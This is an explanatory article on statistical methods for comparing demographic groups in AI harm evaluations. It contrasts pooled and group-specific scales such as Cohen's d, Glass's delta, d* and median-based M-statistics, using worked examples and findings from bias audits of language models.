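# Pooled and group-specific scaling in demographic evaluations of AI harm

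## How harm evaluations compare demographic groups

A demographic evaluation of AI harm tests whether an AI system treats people in one group worse than people in another. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer a user's text (the prompt). The evaluator sends the model many prompts that mention or hint at a person's sex, race, religion or age, scores each answer for harm, and compares the scores across groups. Harm can mean a refusal to help, a demeaning stereotype, or police officers sent after a man because of his clothes.

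To compare demographic groups, evaluators subtract one score from another. They often divide the difference by a measure of how much the scores vary, which they often estimate from all groups together. The choice of divisor can change which groups appear to fare badly, and how badly.

### From a prompt to a paired difference

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eleven language models sort emergency calls by urgency. In one of its fifteen scenarios, a caller reports that a man left a backpack at a subway station and walked away quickly. The researchers wrote two versions of this call, identical except that one includes a sign that the man is Muslim, either an item of Islamic dress or a Muslim name. The version without the sign is the baseline. Each model read the call with definitions of five priority levels and chose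 one, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). The researchers ran each version 30 times per model and language, adding stock phrases such as "Hello, yes, okay" to the start and end of the call. In each run, both versions got the same phrases, so that any effect of the phrasing would cancel out.

For ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the English version with the religious sign came out an average of 0.967 levels more urgent than the baseline. The average difference across all eleven models was 0.385 levels.

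In symbols, if $Y_{gi}$ is the harm score for prompt $i$ when it signals group $g$, and $Y_{0i}$ is the score for the baseline version of that prompt, the paired difference is

$$D_{gi} = Y_{gi} - Y_{0i}.$$

A positive $D_{gi}$ means more harm when the prompt signals the group. The group's disparity is the typical value of $D_{gi}$ over its prompts, in the original units (here, priority levels). The baseline need not be neutral. For gender, Guey and colleagues used the male-coded call as the baseline and subtracted its score from that of the female-coded call.

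Prompts can signal a demographic group in several ways. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses plain description, attaching each of eight combinations of age, gender and nationality to the same request for advice. In the fairness test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the user gives a name more common among men (Brian) or women (Ashley), then asks for something like a fairytale. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares description with dialect. Some of its prompts open with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others give the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the English of Singapore. The description raised refusals for Black users, whereas dialect brought the chance of a refusal close to zero. A disparity therefore depends on the signal as much as on the group, so two evaluations of the same group may not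 measure the same thing.

The dispatch audit gets its score directly from the model's answer. Open-ended answers need a judge, which is usually another language model. OpenAI uses an older model, GPT-4o, to rate the answers to male and female names for harmful differences in stereotype, over more than 600 prompts. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used one judge to decide whether each answer was a refusal. On 60 transcripts labelled by human annotators, the judge matched the majority label 88% of the time. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three judges, each of which gave yes/no flags and severity ratings. A judge's random errors remain after the subtraction and make the paired differences more spread out than the model's behaviour alone would.

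### Benchmarks without pairs

Some widely used benchmarks have no baseline version to subtract. The standard example is BOLD, a set of prompts for open-ended text generation. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), it holds 23,679 prompts covering 43 demographic subgroups. Each prompt is the start of a Wikipedia sentence in which a group term appears early, typically the first five words and the term, and the model continues the sentence. Prompts about actresses and prompts about actors come from different articles about different people, so no prompt in one group has a matching prompt in the other. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), which used BOLD alongside other tests, compared each group's overall result with that of a reference group.

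Comparing demographic groups mixes the model's treatment of each group with other differences between the prompts. For example, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) documents that groups appear at different rates in a benchmark's toxic and benign prompts, which inflates the refusal rates for some groups. A group that appears mostly in toxic prompts will see many refusals even if group identity has no effect on the model's responses.

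Evaluators can often build the missing pairs. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) removes the group term from BOLD prompts, turning "Jewish physicist" into "physicist", and compares the outputs. Haq and Saldías put different user profiles in front of each of 2,219 BOLD prompts. Weeber and colleagues' own method falls between pairs and unmatched prompts. They wrote short descriptions of people in which several attributes vary at once, then used regression to estimate how changing one attribute affects the rating when the others are held constant. On a seven-point scale of social closeness, models rated men up to 0.26 points worse than women.

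Even with matched contexts, results depend a good deal on whether the model judges one group at a time or compares two. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models either a yes/no question about one person or a question that forced a choice between two. Their measure, the parity gap, is the average difference in preference between two targets across matched contexts, and runs from −1 to 1. On one benchmark about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.77 in favour of women under forced choice and roughly zero when asked about one person at a time, a difference that no choice of divisor would remove.

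### Location, scale and extreme values

Suppose an evaluator has seven prompts for one group, scored for harm from 0 to 100, with paired differences of −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The location of these differences, meaning where the values sit, can be summarized by the mean or by the median (the middle value in order), both of which are 2 here. Their scale is a number that measures how spread out they are.

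The usual scale is the standard deviation. To calculate it, we square each value's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of values, and take the square root. Here that gives $\sqrt{42/6} \approx 2.6$. An alternative is the median absolute difference, which is the middle value after dropping the minus signs. The list becomes 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, so the median absolute difference is 2.

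| Paired differences | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Median absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| −2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 76 | 12 | 2 | 28.3 | 2 |
| 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 26 | 22 | 22 | 2.6 | 22 |

In the second row, one value changes from 6 to 76, which makes it an outlier (a value far from the others) and its prompt an outlier prompt. The mean rises sixfold and the standard deviation more than tenfold, while the two median-based measures do not change.

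The third row adds 20 to every value in the first, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged. But the median absolute difference rises to 22, because it measures distance from zero rather than from the group's centre. It is easy to confuse with the median absolute deviation, which subtracts the median first and equals 2 in all three rows. The median absolute difference therefore resists a single extreme value but grows when the whole group shifts.

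A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. Under a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the first row, a value of 76 would lie about 28 standard deviations out and would never occur in practice. Harm scores seem to have heavy tails. Abhishek and colleagues, who ran 901 socially sensitive prompts on eleven models, describe their prompt-level distributions as heavy-tailed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest risk in their test, the average risk score was 0.158 over all prompts and 1.689 over the worst 5%. However, heavy tails in the scores may not carry over to the paired differences, because an extreme prompt that scores equally badly in both versions has a difference of zero.

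The dispatch audit measures differences more directly. In 34 of Guey and colleagues' 330 combinations of model, scenario and language, the average difference was at least half a priority level in either direction. All 34 involved calls where the right priority was open to judgment, such as loitering or an abandoned bag. For violence in progress, the average size of the difference was 0.015 levels. Large differences in these data are therefore rare but not accidental, because they occur where the model had discretion. Calling a prompt an outlier doesn't explain why it differs from the rest.

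### Why evaluators divide by a scale

One reason to put harm scores on a common scale is to combine them. The scores take forms such as priority levels, refusal rates and judge ratings, which can't be meaningfully averaged as they are. *HALF* (2025), a framework that covers nine areas of use, gives severe areas such as medical decision support a weight of 3, moderate areas 2, and mild areas such as news summarisation 1. These weights work as intended only if scores are comparable across areas. If one area were scored from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the first would dominate the average even if it had the lowest weight.

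Abhishek and colleagues put their judges' flags and ratings on a range from 0 to 1. This makes different measures partly comparable because they share the same end points, but their spreads can still differ. Differences of 0.3 may be routine on one measure, while on another nearly everything falls within 0.01 of zero. Dividing each measure by a scale puts it in units of its own typical variation.

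Cohen's d divides a mean difference by a pooled standard deviation, mainly so that readers can compare results across studies. This division can change which result is larger. In a scenario where someone reports being followed home, DeepSeek V3.2 rated the female-coded call 1.467 levels more urgent than the male-coded one in Mandarin, and ERNIE 4.5 rated it 0.933 levels more urgent in English. But Guey and colleagues report a larger d for ERNIE (5.20) than for DeepSeek (2.22), because ERNIE's answers varied much less from run to run. Which model is "more biased" here depends on whether one cares about the size of the shift or its consistency, though the size in levels is presumably what matters to a caller waiting for the police.

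Language models change their answers for many trivial reasons, so a difference between groups means little until one knows how large such changes usually are. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%, and the two rates were statistically indistinguishable. Still, when they applied the same method to short professional biographies, they found a clear gender bias in how models guessed occupations.

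The standard way to make this judgement for paired differences is to use the t statistic, which is the mean divided by its standard error (the standard deviation over the square root of the number of prompts). The t statistic is $2/(2.65/\sqrt{7}) = 2.0$ for the first list in the table and 1.1 for the second. The second list has the lower value even though its mean is six times as large, because the outlier raises the standard error by a larger factor than it raises the mean.

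### The vocabulary of causal studies

Statisticians in medicine had to choose a scale for several groups at once before anyone ran these audits, and their terms carry over fairly well. Fan and Small (2024), in *A subgroup-aware scoring approach to the study of effect modification*, analysed 1,560 matched pairs from a malaria programme in West Africa, each with a treated and an untreated person of similar age and the same sex. Their basic quantity is the treated-minus-control difference for pair $i$ in subgroup $g$, which they also write $D_{gi}$.

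| Term | In the malaria study | In a harm evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Insecticide spraying and a drug | The demographic signal |
| Matched pair | A treated and an untreated person | Two versions of one prompt |
| Outcome | Frequency of the parasite in the blood | The harm score |
| Subgroup | Young children, for example | The demographic group |
| Effect modification | A larger effect in young children | A disparity that differs between groups |

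Evaluators have one advantage over the malaria researchers because they write both versions of the prompt, so no hidden trait determines which version carries the signal. But they cannot change only the group. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment because it also changes the wording, which the model may react to. The comparison is also inexact because the malaria treatment was the same for every subgroup, whereas each demographic group has its own signal.

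Fan and Small are concerned about a test that divides all differences by one median absolute difference, computed over every pair in the study, and then caps the extreme ones. They show that this shared scale "can confuse effect modification with outliers". Their evidence comes from the malaria data, simulations and mathematical derivation, and they did not test the result on AI evaluations. A shared scale can fail in two ways when applied to harm scores. A few extreme prompts in one group can inflate the scale and shrink every group's standardised disparity. A cap set by the shared scale can also clip a large, real disparity in one group as if it were a set of outliers.

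## Dividing every group's score by one pooled standard deviation

The best-known shared scale is the pooled standard deviation. It is the divisor in Cohen's d, which social scientists use more than any other measure of how far apart two groups are. For two groups with means $\bar X_1$ and $\bar X_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$,

$$d = \frac{\bar X_1 - \bar X_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}.$$

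The fraction under the root is an average of the two groups' variances (the squared standard deviations), weighted by their degrees of freedom. A group's degrees of freedom is its number of values minus one. Each additional group adds its variance times its degrees of freedom to the numerator, and its degrees of freedom to the denominator.

An evaluator with paired differences can also divide by a pooled standard deviation. Each group's standardised disparity is then $\bar D_g/s_p$, where $\bar D_g$ is the group's mean paired difference and $s_p$ pools the standard deviations of the groups' differences. Dividing by only the group's own standard deviation gives $d_z$, in the notation of *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013).

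The size of a standardized disparity depends heavily on whether the divisor is the standard deviation of the raw scores or of the differences between paired scores. If the scores for both prompt versions have standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$, their differences have standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. At $r = 0.5$ this equals $s$. At $r = 0.95$, which is plausible when two prompts differ by one word, it is about a third of $s$, so the same disparity comes out about three times as large. Two audits that both report "Cohen's d" may therefore be using different units.

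### The equal-variance assumption

Pooling assumes that all groups have the same true variance, so that their sample standard deviations differ only by chance. According to *Robust Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Standardized Mean Difference*, this assumption fits experiments in which a treatment shifts the mean without changing the spread. It fits less well when individuals respond differently to the treatment, or when the groups occur naturally and have different variances to begin with.

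Harm evaluations probably violate the assumption of equal spread often. A signal that changes scores on some prompts but not others, as in the dispatch audit, increases both the mean and the spread of the paired differences.

The judge's random errors also increase the standard deviation. *Rethinking Cohen's d* (Brandmaier, 2026) proposes reading the d as "detectability" because of such measurement error. If a quarter of the variance is judge error, d falls to about 87% of what a perfect judge would give. If the judge is erratic on only one group's prompts, such as those in dialect, that error raises the pooled standard deviation and so shrinks every other group's score too.

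The pooled standard deviation differs from a single standard deviation of all the differences because it measures each value from its own group's mean. Adding 20 points to every difference in one group leaves it unchanged, so a large, uniform disparity doesn't inflate the scale. Cohen's d also has no cap, so the disparity isn't clipped. Tests that combine a cap with a median-based scale measured from zero can understate such a disparity. However, a few extreme prompts can inflate the pooled standard deviation and shrink every group's score.

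### One prompt that hides another group's disparity

Suppose an evaluator has ten paired differences for each of two groups. Group A's differences are five 2s and five 3s, so every prompt scored as slightly more harmful when it signalled the group. Group B's differences are three 0s, three 1s, three −1s and one 60.

The squared distances from the group mean add up to 2.5 in group A and 3,246 in group B. We divide their total, 3,248.5, by the 18 degrees of freedom to get 180.5. The square root, 13.43, is the pooled standard deviation.

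| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ pooled SD | Same, without the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 3.54 |
| Group B | 6 | 0 | 18.99 | 0.45 | 0 |

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary, but people still use them. By that rule, group A's consistent disparity falls just short of a small effect, while group B's disparity, which comes from a single prompt, is close to a medium one. Removing that prompt lowers the pooled standard deviation to 0.71 and raises group A's score to 3.54, even though group A's own results haven't changed.

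A more extreme prompt would lower group A's score further without changing group B's. If the 60 were 600, A would score 0.02 and B would still score 0.45. The outlier raises B's mean and the pooled standard deviation in nearly the same proportion, so B's score barely depends on how extreme the outlier is.

Adding more groups reduces the outlier's effect, but slowly. With nine groups like A and one like B, the pooled standard deviation is 6.03 and each of the nine scores 0.41. Without the 60, each would score 4.42, so one prompt in a hundred can cut the scores of nine unrelated groups by a factor of more than ten.

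The outlier also distorts a direct comparison of the two groups. Cohen's d for A minus B is $(2.5-6)/13.43 = -0.26$, which suggests that B fares slightly worse. Without the outlier, d is $+3.54$, which suggests that A fares worse. Changing the divisor can't correct the sign, because the outlier shifts B's mean as well as the standard deviation.

### How group size changes Cohen's d

The pooled standard deviation has a second weakness, even without outliers, because it depends on how many prompts come from each group. Suppose the mean harm scores of two groups differ by 1 point, and their standard deviations are 1 and 3. If 900 prompts come from the low-spread group and 100 from the high-spread group, the pooled standard deviation is 1.34 and d is 0.75. If the sizes are swapped, the pooled standard deviation rises to 2.86 and d falls to 0.35, although the model treats both groups exactly as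 before.

Delacre, Lakens and colleagues (2021), in *Why Hedges' g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*, give the general rule that d comes out too small when the larger group also has the larger variance, and too large when the larger group has the smaller variance. They consider equal variances so rare in practice that they recommend abandoning the pooled version.

Statisticians dealt with the same problem in significance tests long ago. Student's t-test, the traditional test for a difference between two means, uses the pooled standard deviation. Welch's test instead divides each group's variance by that group's own size:

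$$t_{\text{Welch}} = \frac{\bar X_1 - \bar X_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

With 900 low-spread and 100 high-spread prompts, Student's t is 7.1 and Welch's is 3.3. Student's test overstates the evidence because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 high-spread prompts, and the pooled standard deviation of 1.34 is too small for them. With the sizes swapped, Student's t is 3.3 and Welch's is 7.1. Delacre and colleagues note that researchers increasingly use Welch's test by default. Many of them presumably still report a pooled d next to it, which assumes equal standard deviations even though Welch's test does not.

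### Glass's delta, Shieh's d and d*

Three better-known alternatives keep the difference in means on top and change only the divisor.

Glass's delta divides by the standard deviation of the control group alone, which in a harm evaluation would be the baseline prompts. It measures how far a group has moved relative to the ordinary variation of the baseline. Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, reports that Gene Glass chose this because, when an experiment compares several treatments with one control, pooling the control with each treatment in turn can turn identical differences into different scores. For example, suppose two groups both score 1 point above a baseline with a standard deviation of 1, and their own standard deviations are 1 and 3. With equal numbers of prompts, pooling gives 1.00 for the first group and 0.45 for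 the second, while Glass's delta gives 1.00 for both. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) recommends considering the control group's standard deviation for the same reason.

That reasoning fits demographic evaluations well, since they often compare many groups with one baseline. But someone has to choose the baseline. If the dispatch audit had used the female-coded call as its baseline for gender, it could have found a different effect size in the same data. Glass's delta also ignores the other group's spread. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis* that this group's standard deviation could go from 0.01 to 100 without changing the result.

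Shieh's d comes from Welch's test. It divides the difference between the two groups' means by $\sqrt{s_1^2/q_1 + s_2^2/q_2}$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the groups' shares of all prompts, and it equals Welch's t divided by the square root of the total number of prompts. It is best read as the strength of the evidence per prompt, given how the evaluator divided the prompts between groups. Shieh (2013), in *Confidence intervals and sample size calculations for the standardized mean difference*, argues that when variances are unequal, a proper standardised effect must account for the groups' relative sizes. The drawback is that the score changes when the evaluator adds prompts to one group. When sizes and variances are equal, Shieh's d is half of Cohen's d, so Cohen's labels of small, medium and large don't apply to it.

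The last alternative, d*, divides the gap by the square root of the plain average of the two variances, $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$. It expresses the gap in units of the groups' average spread and weights both groups equally, however many prompts each has. Shieh objects that this average has no theoretical justification and does not match the variance of the difference in means unless the groups are equal in size. Others object that it describes an artificial population, because neither group has that variance.

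Here are the results for the earlier example, a difference of 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 3:

| Measure | 900 low-spread, 100 high-spread | 100 low-spread, 900 high-spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Glass's delta, low-spread group as baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glass's delta, high-spread group as baseline | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shieh's d | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| d* | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Cohen's d and Shieh's d move in opposite directions when the sizes are swapped. Glass's delta and d* stay put.

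### Bias and variance in simulations

Delacre and colleagues used simulated data to compare the bias of these measures (how far the average estimate lies from the true value) and their variance (how much the estimates scatter). They generated 100,000 datasets for each of 1,008 scenarios, with 20, 50 or 100 values per group and one group's standard deviation up to ten times the other's. In three quarters of the scenarios, the data had tails as heavy as the 99th percentile of 1,567 distributions from psychology and education journals.

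All the measures in the comparison included a correction for small samples, because d tends to be too large when there are few data. Cohen's d with this correction is called Hedges' g, and is roughly $d \times (1 - 3/(4N-9))$ for $N$ values in total. The corrected d* is called g*.

With bell-curve data, all of them had almost no bias. With heavy tails, they differed:

- When the variances were equal, Hedges' g did as well as g* and Shieh's d in groups of equal size, and better than both in groups of unequal size. Glass's delta did worse in groups of equal size and was never the best choice.
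- When the variances were unequal, Glass's delta was sometimes the most accurate and sometimes much the worst, depending on features of the data that a researcher can't control.
- Shieh's d worked well in groups of similar size, but its bias grew as the sizes moved apart. Adding data to one group could make the estimate worse.
- Across all scenarios, the authors judged g* the best.

This was a change of mind for Lakens, who in 2013 had advised reporting Glass's delta whenever standard deviations differ substantially.

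Delacre and colleagues left Hedges' g out of the comparison for unequal variances, even though its bias there was very small. Hedges' g and the true value it estimates both use a pooled standard deviation, so both change with the group sizes, and comparing the estimate with the true value cannot reveal the distortion. This may explain why an earlier simulation study, *The accuracy of effect-size estimates under normals and contaminated normals in meta-analysis* (2019), favoured pooling. It found that under unequal variances Hedges' g had less bias and narrower confidence intervals than Cohen's d or Glass's delta, but it did not test d*.

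Shi and colleagues are less satisfied with g*, which kept some bias in their simulations of small samples. They propose using the geometric mean of the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{s_1 s_2}$, which allows an exact correction for normally distributed data. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, they reanalysed 37 results on mental stimulation and quality of life in older people, and one result rose from 3.44 with Hedges' g to 10.5 with the geometric version.

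None of these simulations used harm scores from AI systems. The heavy-tailed simulations are probably the closest match to such scores, but Delacre and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions so extreme that no measure of this type would be robust, and that they ranked the measures only against one another.

### The case for pooling

If the groups have equal variances, pooling gives the most precise estimate of their common standard deviation, as Hedges argued in reply to Glass. The gain is large for small groups. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten values has a standard error of about 24% of the true value. Pooling ten such groups reduces the standard error to about 7%.

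A more precise scale also reduces the upward bias that the small-sample correction must remove. In Hedges's example of an experiment with five people per group, dividing by the control group's standard deviation overestimates the effect by about 25%, compared with about 11% for the pooled standard deviation. This difference matters for evaluations with only a dozen or so scenarios per group.

Another advantage of pooling is that it can't change the order of groups that share one scale. Group A scored 0.19 and group B 0.45, the same ratio as their means of 2.5 and 6. Dividing each mean by its own group's standard deviation reverses their order, giving A 4.74 and B 0.32. This seems to describe these data better, but it could also rank a trivial disparity first just because it was very consistent.

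So within a single evaluation, an inflated shared scale doesn't change the ranking. It becomes a problem when someone compares 0.19 with a fixed threshold, or with a score from another model or benchmark. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, warn that Cohen's d and Hedges' g are highly sensitive to the variability within each study, which can distort the conclusions of reviews that combine these measures.

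### Why unpooled versions don't solve the outlier problem

Delacre and colleagues make a good case for d* over Cohen's d when group sizes and variances differ, but using d* doesn't change the result for group A. When two groups have the same number of prompts, the plain average of their variances equals the weighted average, so d* and Cohen's d are identical.

The other unpooled versions also use standard deviations, which a single extreme value can inflate. The table shows each divisor for groups A and B, with and without the 60.

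| Divisor | With the 60 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled standard deviation (Cohen's d) | 13.43 | 0.71 |
| Root of the average variance (d*) | 13.43 | 0.72 |
| Shieh's divisor | 26.87 | 1.45 |
| Geometric average | 3.16 | 0.68 |
| Group B's standard deviation | 18.99 | 0.87 |
| Group A's standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The geometric average is less affected than the others, but one outlying prompt still makes it nearly five times as large. Only group A's own standard deviation is unaffected, because the outlier is in the other group.

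Glass's delta gives similar protection. It divides by the standard deviation of the baseline scores alone, so an extreme answer to a prompt that signals group B cannot shrink group A's score. However, an extreme answer to a baseline prompt would shrink every group's score.

A more thorough repair replaces the standard deviation itself. *Robust Confidence Intervals for Effect Size* describes a version of Cohen's d that leaves the lowest and highest fifths of each group's values out of the mean. For the spread, it uses a Winsorized standard deviation, which replaces each of those values with the nearest remaining one, so the 60 in group B becomes a 1. The formula then pools the two groups as usual and multiplies the result by 0.643 to make the scores comparable with Cohen's d for bell-curve data.

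Pooling the standard deviation across the groups' paired differences gives a shared scale of 0.72, and scores of 2.2 for group A and 0.15 for group B. Group A's disparity is visible again, but group B's extreme prompt barely shows in the results, which is a problem if the answer to that prompt was seriously harmful.

The scale is still pooled, so a group whose differences vary widely throughout will shrink the other groups' scores, and group sizes still affect how much. The protection also fails when extreme values make up more than a fifth of a group. If three of group B's ten differences were 60, the third-highest value would be 60, and the shared scale would rise from 0.72 to about 20.

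## M-statistics with one median scale for all groups

An M-statistic tests whether a group's paired differences are shifted further from zero than chance would explain. It measures spread with a median instead of a standard deviation, and limits any one prompt's influence. The version that Fan and Small criticise uses one median computed across all groups.

### From paired differences to a trimmed sum

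The calculation has five steps:

1. Drop the minus signs to get the absolute differences $|D_{gi}|$.
2. Find their median over all groups, $h_0$.
3. Divide each absolute difference by $h_0$.
4. Apply a function $\psi$ (psi), which leaves values up to 3 unchanged and replaces larger ones with 3.
5. Put the minus signs back and add up the results within each group.

In symbols,

$$T_g = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(D_{gi})\,\psi\!\left(\frac{|D_{gi}|}{h_0}\right), \qquad \psi(d) = \min(d, 3).$$

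In the discussion of Cohen's d, group A has only 2s and 3s, and group B has values near zero and one 60. In order, their twenty absolute differences are three 0s, six 1s, five 2s, five 3s and the 60. The tenth and eleventh are both 2, so the median is $h_0 = 2$. Dividing by $h_0$ turns group A's values into 1 and 1.5, well under the cap of 3. Group B's 60 becomes 30, which $\psi$ cuts to 3.

| | Mean | $T_g$ | Trimmed mean ($T_g \times h_0 \div 10$) |
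|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Group B | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |

The last column shows the sums converted back to points on the harm score, where a cap of 3 equals 6 points. Group A's value stays at 2.5, and group B's falls from 6 to 0.6.

Using one median scale for all groups fixes the first failure. With the pooled standard deviation, deleting the 60 raised group A's score from 0.19 to 3.54. Here, deleting it leaves $h_0$ at 2 and group A's sum at 12.5, and changing it to 600 has no effect on either group.

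The trimmed mean serves only to make the results easier to read. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum maintains several R packages for these tests. In the manual for one of them, *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 2025), he warns that the statistic, as his function normally weights it, "is not an estimate of anything". An evaluator who uses an M-statistic as a test should still report the disparity itself.

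### Huber, Maritz and Rosenbaum

The "M" comes from the work of Peter Huber, whose *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992) looked for good ways to estimate the centre of bell-curve data contaminated with some values from elsewhere. An M-estimate of the centre is the number $m$ that solves

$$\sum_i \psi\!\left(\frac{x_i - m}{s}\right) = 0,$$

where $s$ is a scale. If $\psi$ leaves every value as it is, $m$ is the mean. If $\psi$ keeps only the sign of each value, $m$ is the median. A capped $\psi$ gives something in between, closer to the mean when the cap is high and closer to the median when it is low. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with founding the theory of how stable statistical procedures are when their assumptions hold only approximately.

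*A note on exact robust confidence intervals for location* (Maritz, 1979) turned the estimate into an exact test. The test sets $m$ to zero rather than solving for it, and checks whether the sum is further from zero than expected. It does this by flipping the signs of the differences, which requires a scale that stays the same when the signs flip. Huber's scale can change when they do.

Group A's median absolute deviation is 0.5, but it would be 2.5 if the five 3s became −3s. The median absolute difference, measured from zero, is 2.5 in both cases. This is why M-tests use it, even though it grows with a group's disparity.

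Rosenbaum extended the test in 2007 to observational studies, where hidden differences between treated and untreated people may bias the comparison. He kept the median as the scale, but *Towards Robust Matched Observational Studies with General Treatment Types* (2024) allows any positive function of the absolute differences. *Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Comparisons in Matched Observational Studies* (2015) tests several outcomes at once and gives each its own median. A harm evaluation could likewise use separate scales for refusals and stereotype ratings, but this would not settle whether the demographic groups should share each scale.

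### Default settings in the software

The R package submax runs M-tests on several subgroups. Its manual, *Effect Modification in Observational Studies Using the Submax Method* (Rosenbaum, 2025), lists three settings that define the score:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| trim | 3 | Caps scaled differences at this value |
| inner | 0 | Ignores scaled differences up to this value |
| lambda | 1/2 | Chooses the quantile that serves as the scale (1/2 is the median) |

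By default, submax computes one scale from every pair that belongs to at least one of the subgroups under test. It computes a separate scale for each subgroup only if the user requests it.

If the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, a cap of three medians lies about two standard deviations out and limits roughly 4% of them. The default cap varies across Rosenbaum's software. In the 2025 manual for his older package, it is 2.5, with a suggestion to try 2 or 1 for data with long tails. In a sister package, one function has a default of 2.5, while others reset it to 3 (*mscorev function*, Rosenbaum). Two evaluators can therefore run "the default M-test" on the same data and get different results.

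The inner parameter makes the test ignore small differences, which often reflect noise. With inner set to 0.5, the test ignores every difference of up to half the median. This inner trimming often helps a test withstand hidden bias, and Rosenbaum recommends it for samples of about 100 pairs or more, but it also reduces the effective sample size. In simulations with 500 pairs, *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) found that more inner trimming could reduce power when the question was about typical hidden bias instead of the worst case.

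With a shared scale, inner trimming can hide a small but steady disparity in one group. If $h_0$ is 2 and inner is 0.5, a group whose differences are all 0.9 scores zero, even though every prompt came out worse than its baseline.

### The sign-flipping test

To get a p-value from the sum, we assume the signal has no effect. Each difference is then as likely to be positive as negative, with the same size, so the $2^n$ possible patterns of signs for $n$ pairs are equally likely. The one-sided p-value is the share of patterns whose sum is at least as large as the observed sum. All ten of group A's differences are positive and no other pattern gives as large a sum, so its p-value is 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

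Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, analyze six sessions of a market experiment in which prices were higher every time sellers had more market power. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, only the observed one gives an average difference this high, so p is 1/64, or 0.016. They then change one price so that its session's difference goes from 78 to −293. The other five differences are still positive, but the p-value of the test on raw differences rises to 0.406. A test based on ranks gives 0.219.

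An M-statistic on the same six differences gives 0.344 with a cap of three medians and 0.109 with a cap of one median. With so few pairs, the default cap offers little protection.

When $n$ is large, the evaluator can draw sign patterns at random instead of listing them all, or use a normal approximation. If $q_i$ is the absolute value of the $i$th trimmed score, the sum of the scores under random signs has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum q_i^2}$.

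In a randomised experiment, random assignment justifies flipping the signs. A harm evaluation has no random assignment because the model answers both versions of every prompt. The test must therefore assume that, if there is no effect, the two scores are random draws from the same distribution, which makes their difference symmetric around zero. It also assumes that the pairs are independent. Thirty runs of one scenario do not provide thirty independent pairs for generalising beyond the scenarios tested, so an evaluator with that aim should average the runs of each scenario first and flip the signs of the averages. Holt and Sullivan describe the same kind of averaging for experimental sessions and call it conservative.

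Strictly, the test checks the hypothesis that the signal has no effect on any prompt, while evaluators usually want to test whether the average effect is zero. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) proved in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that, for randomised matched pairs with a yes/no outcome, the sign-flipping test on the difference in means is valid for both hypotheses. They also show that when outcomes have more than two values, a randomisation test can reject the hypothesis of zero average effect too often. Their proof is therefore more relevant to refusals than to graded harm scores, and it doesn't cover trimming.

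Trimming can also produce a significant result when the mean difference is zero. Suppose a group has 100 paired differences, of which 90 are −1 and ten are 9, so their mean is zero. Here $h_0$ is 1, so each 9 is trimmed to 3 and the sum is $-90 + 30 = -60$. Under random signs, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{180} \approx 13.4$, which puts it about 4.5 standard deviations below zero. The result would be strong evidence that the model treats this group better than the baseline, even though ten prompts came out much more harmful.

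### How much bad data a median withstands

The breakdown point of a statistic is the share of its data that can take arbitrarily extreme values before the statistic can become arbitrarily large. A single extreme value can make a standard deviation arbitrarily large, while a median stays bounded until about half the data are extreme.

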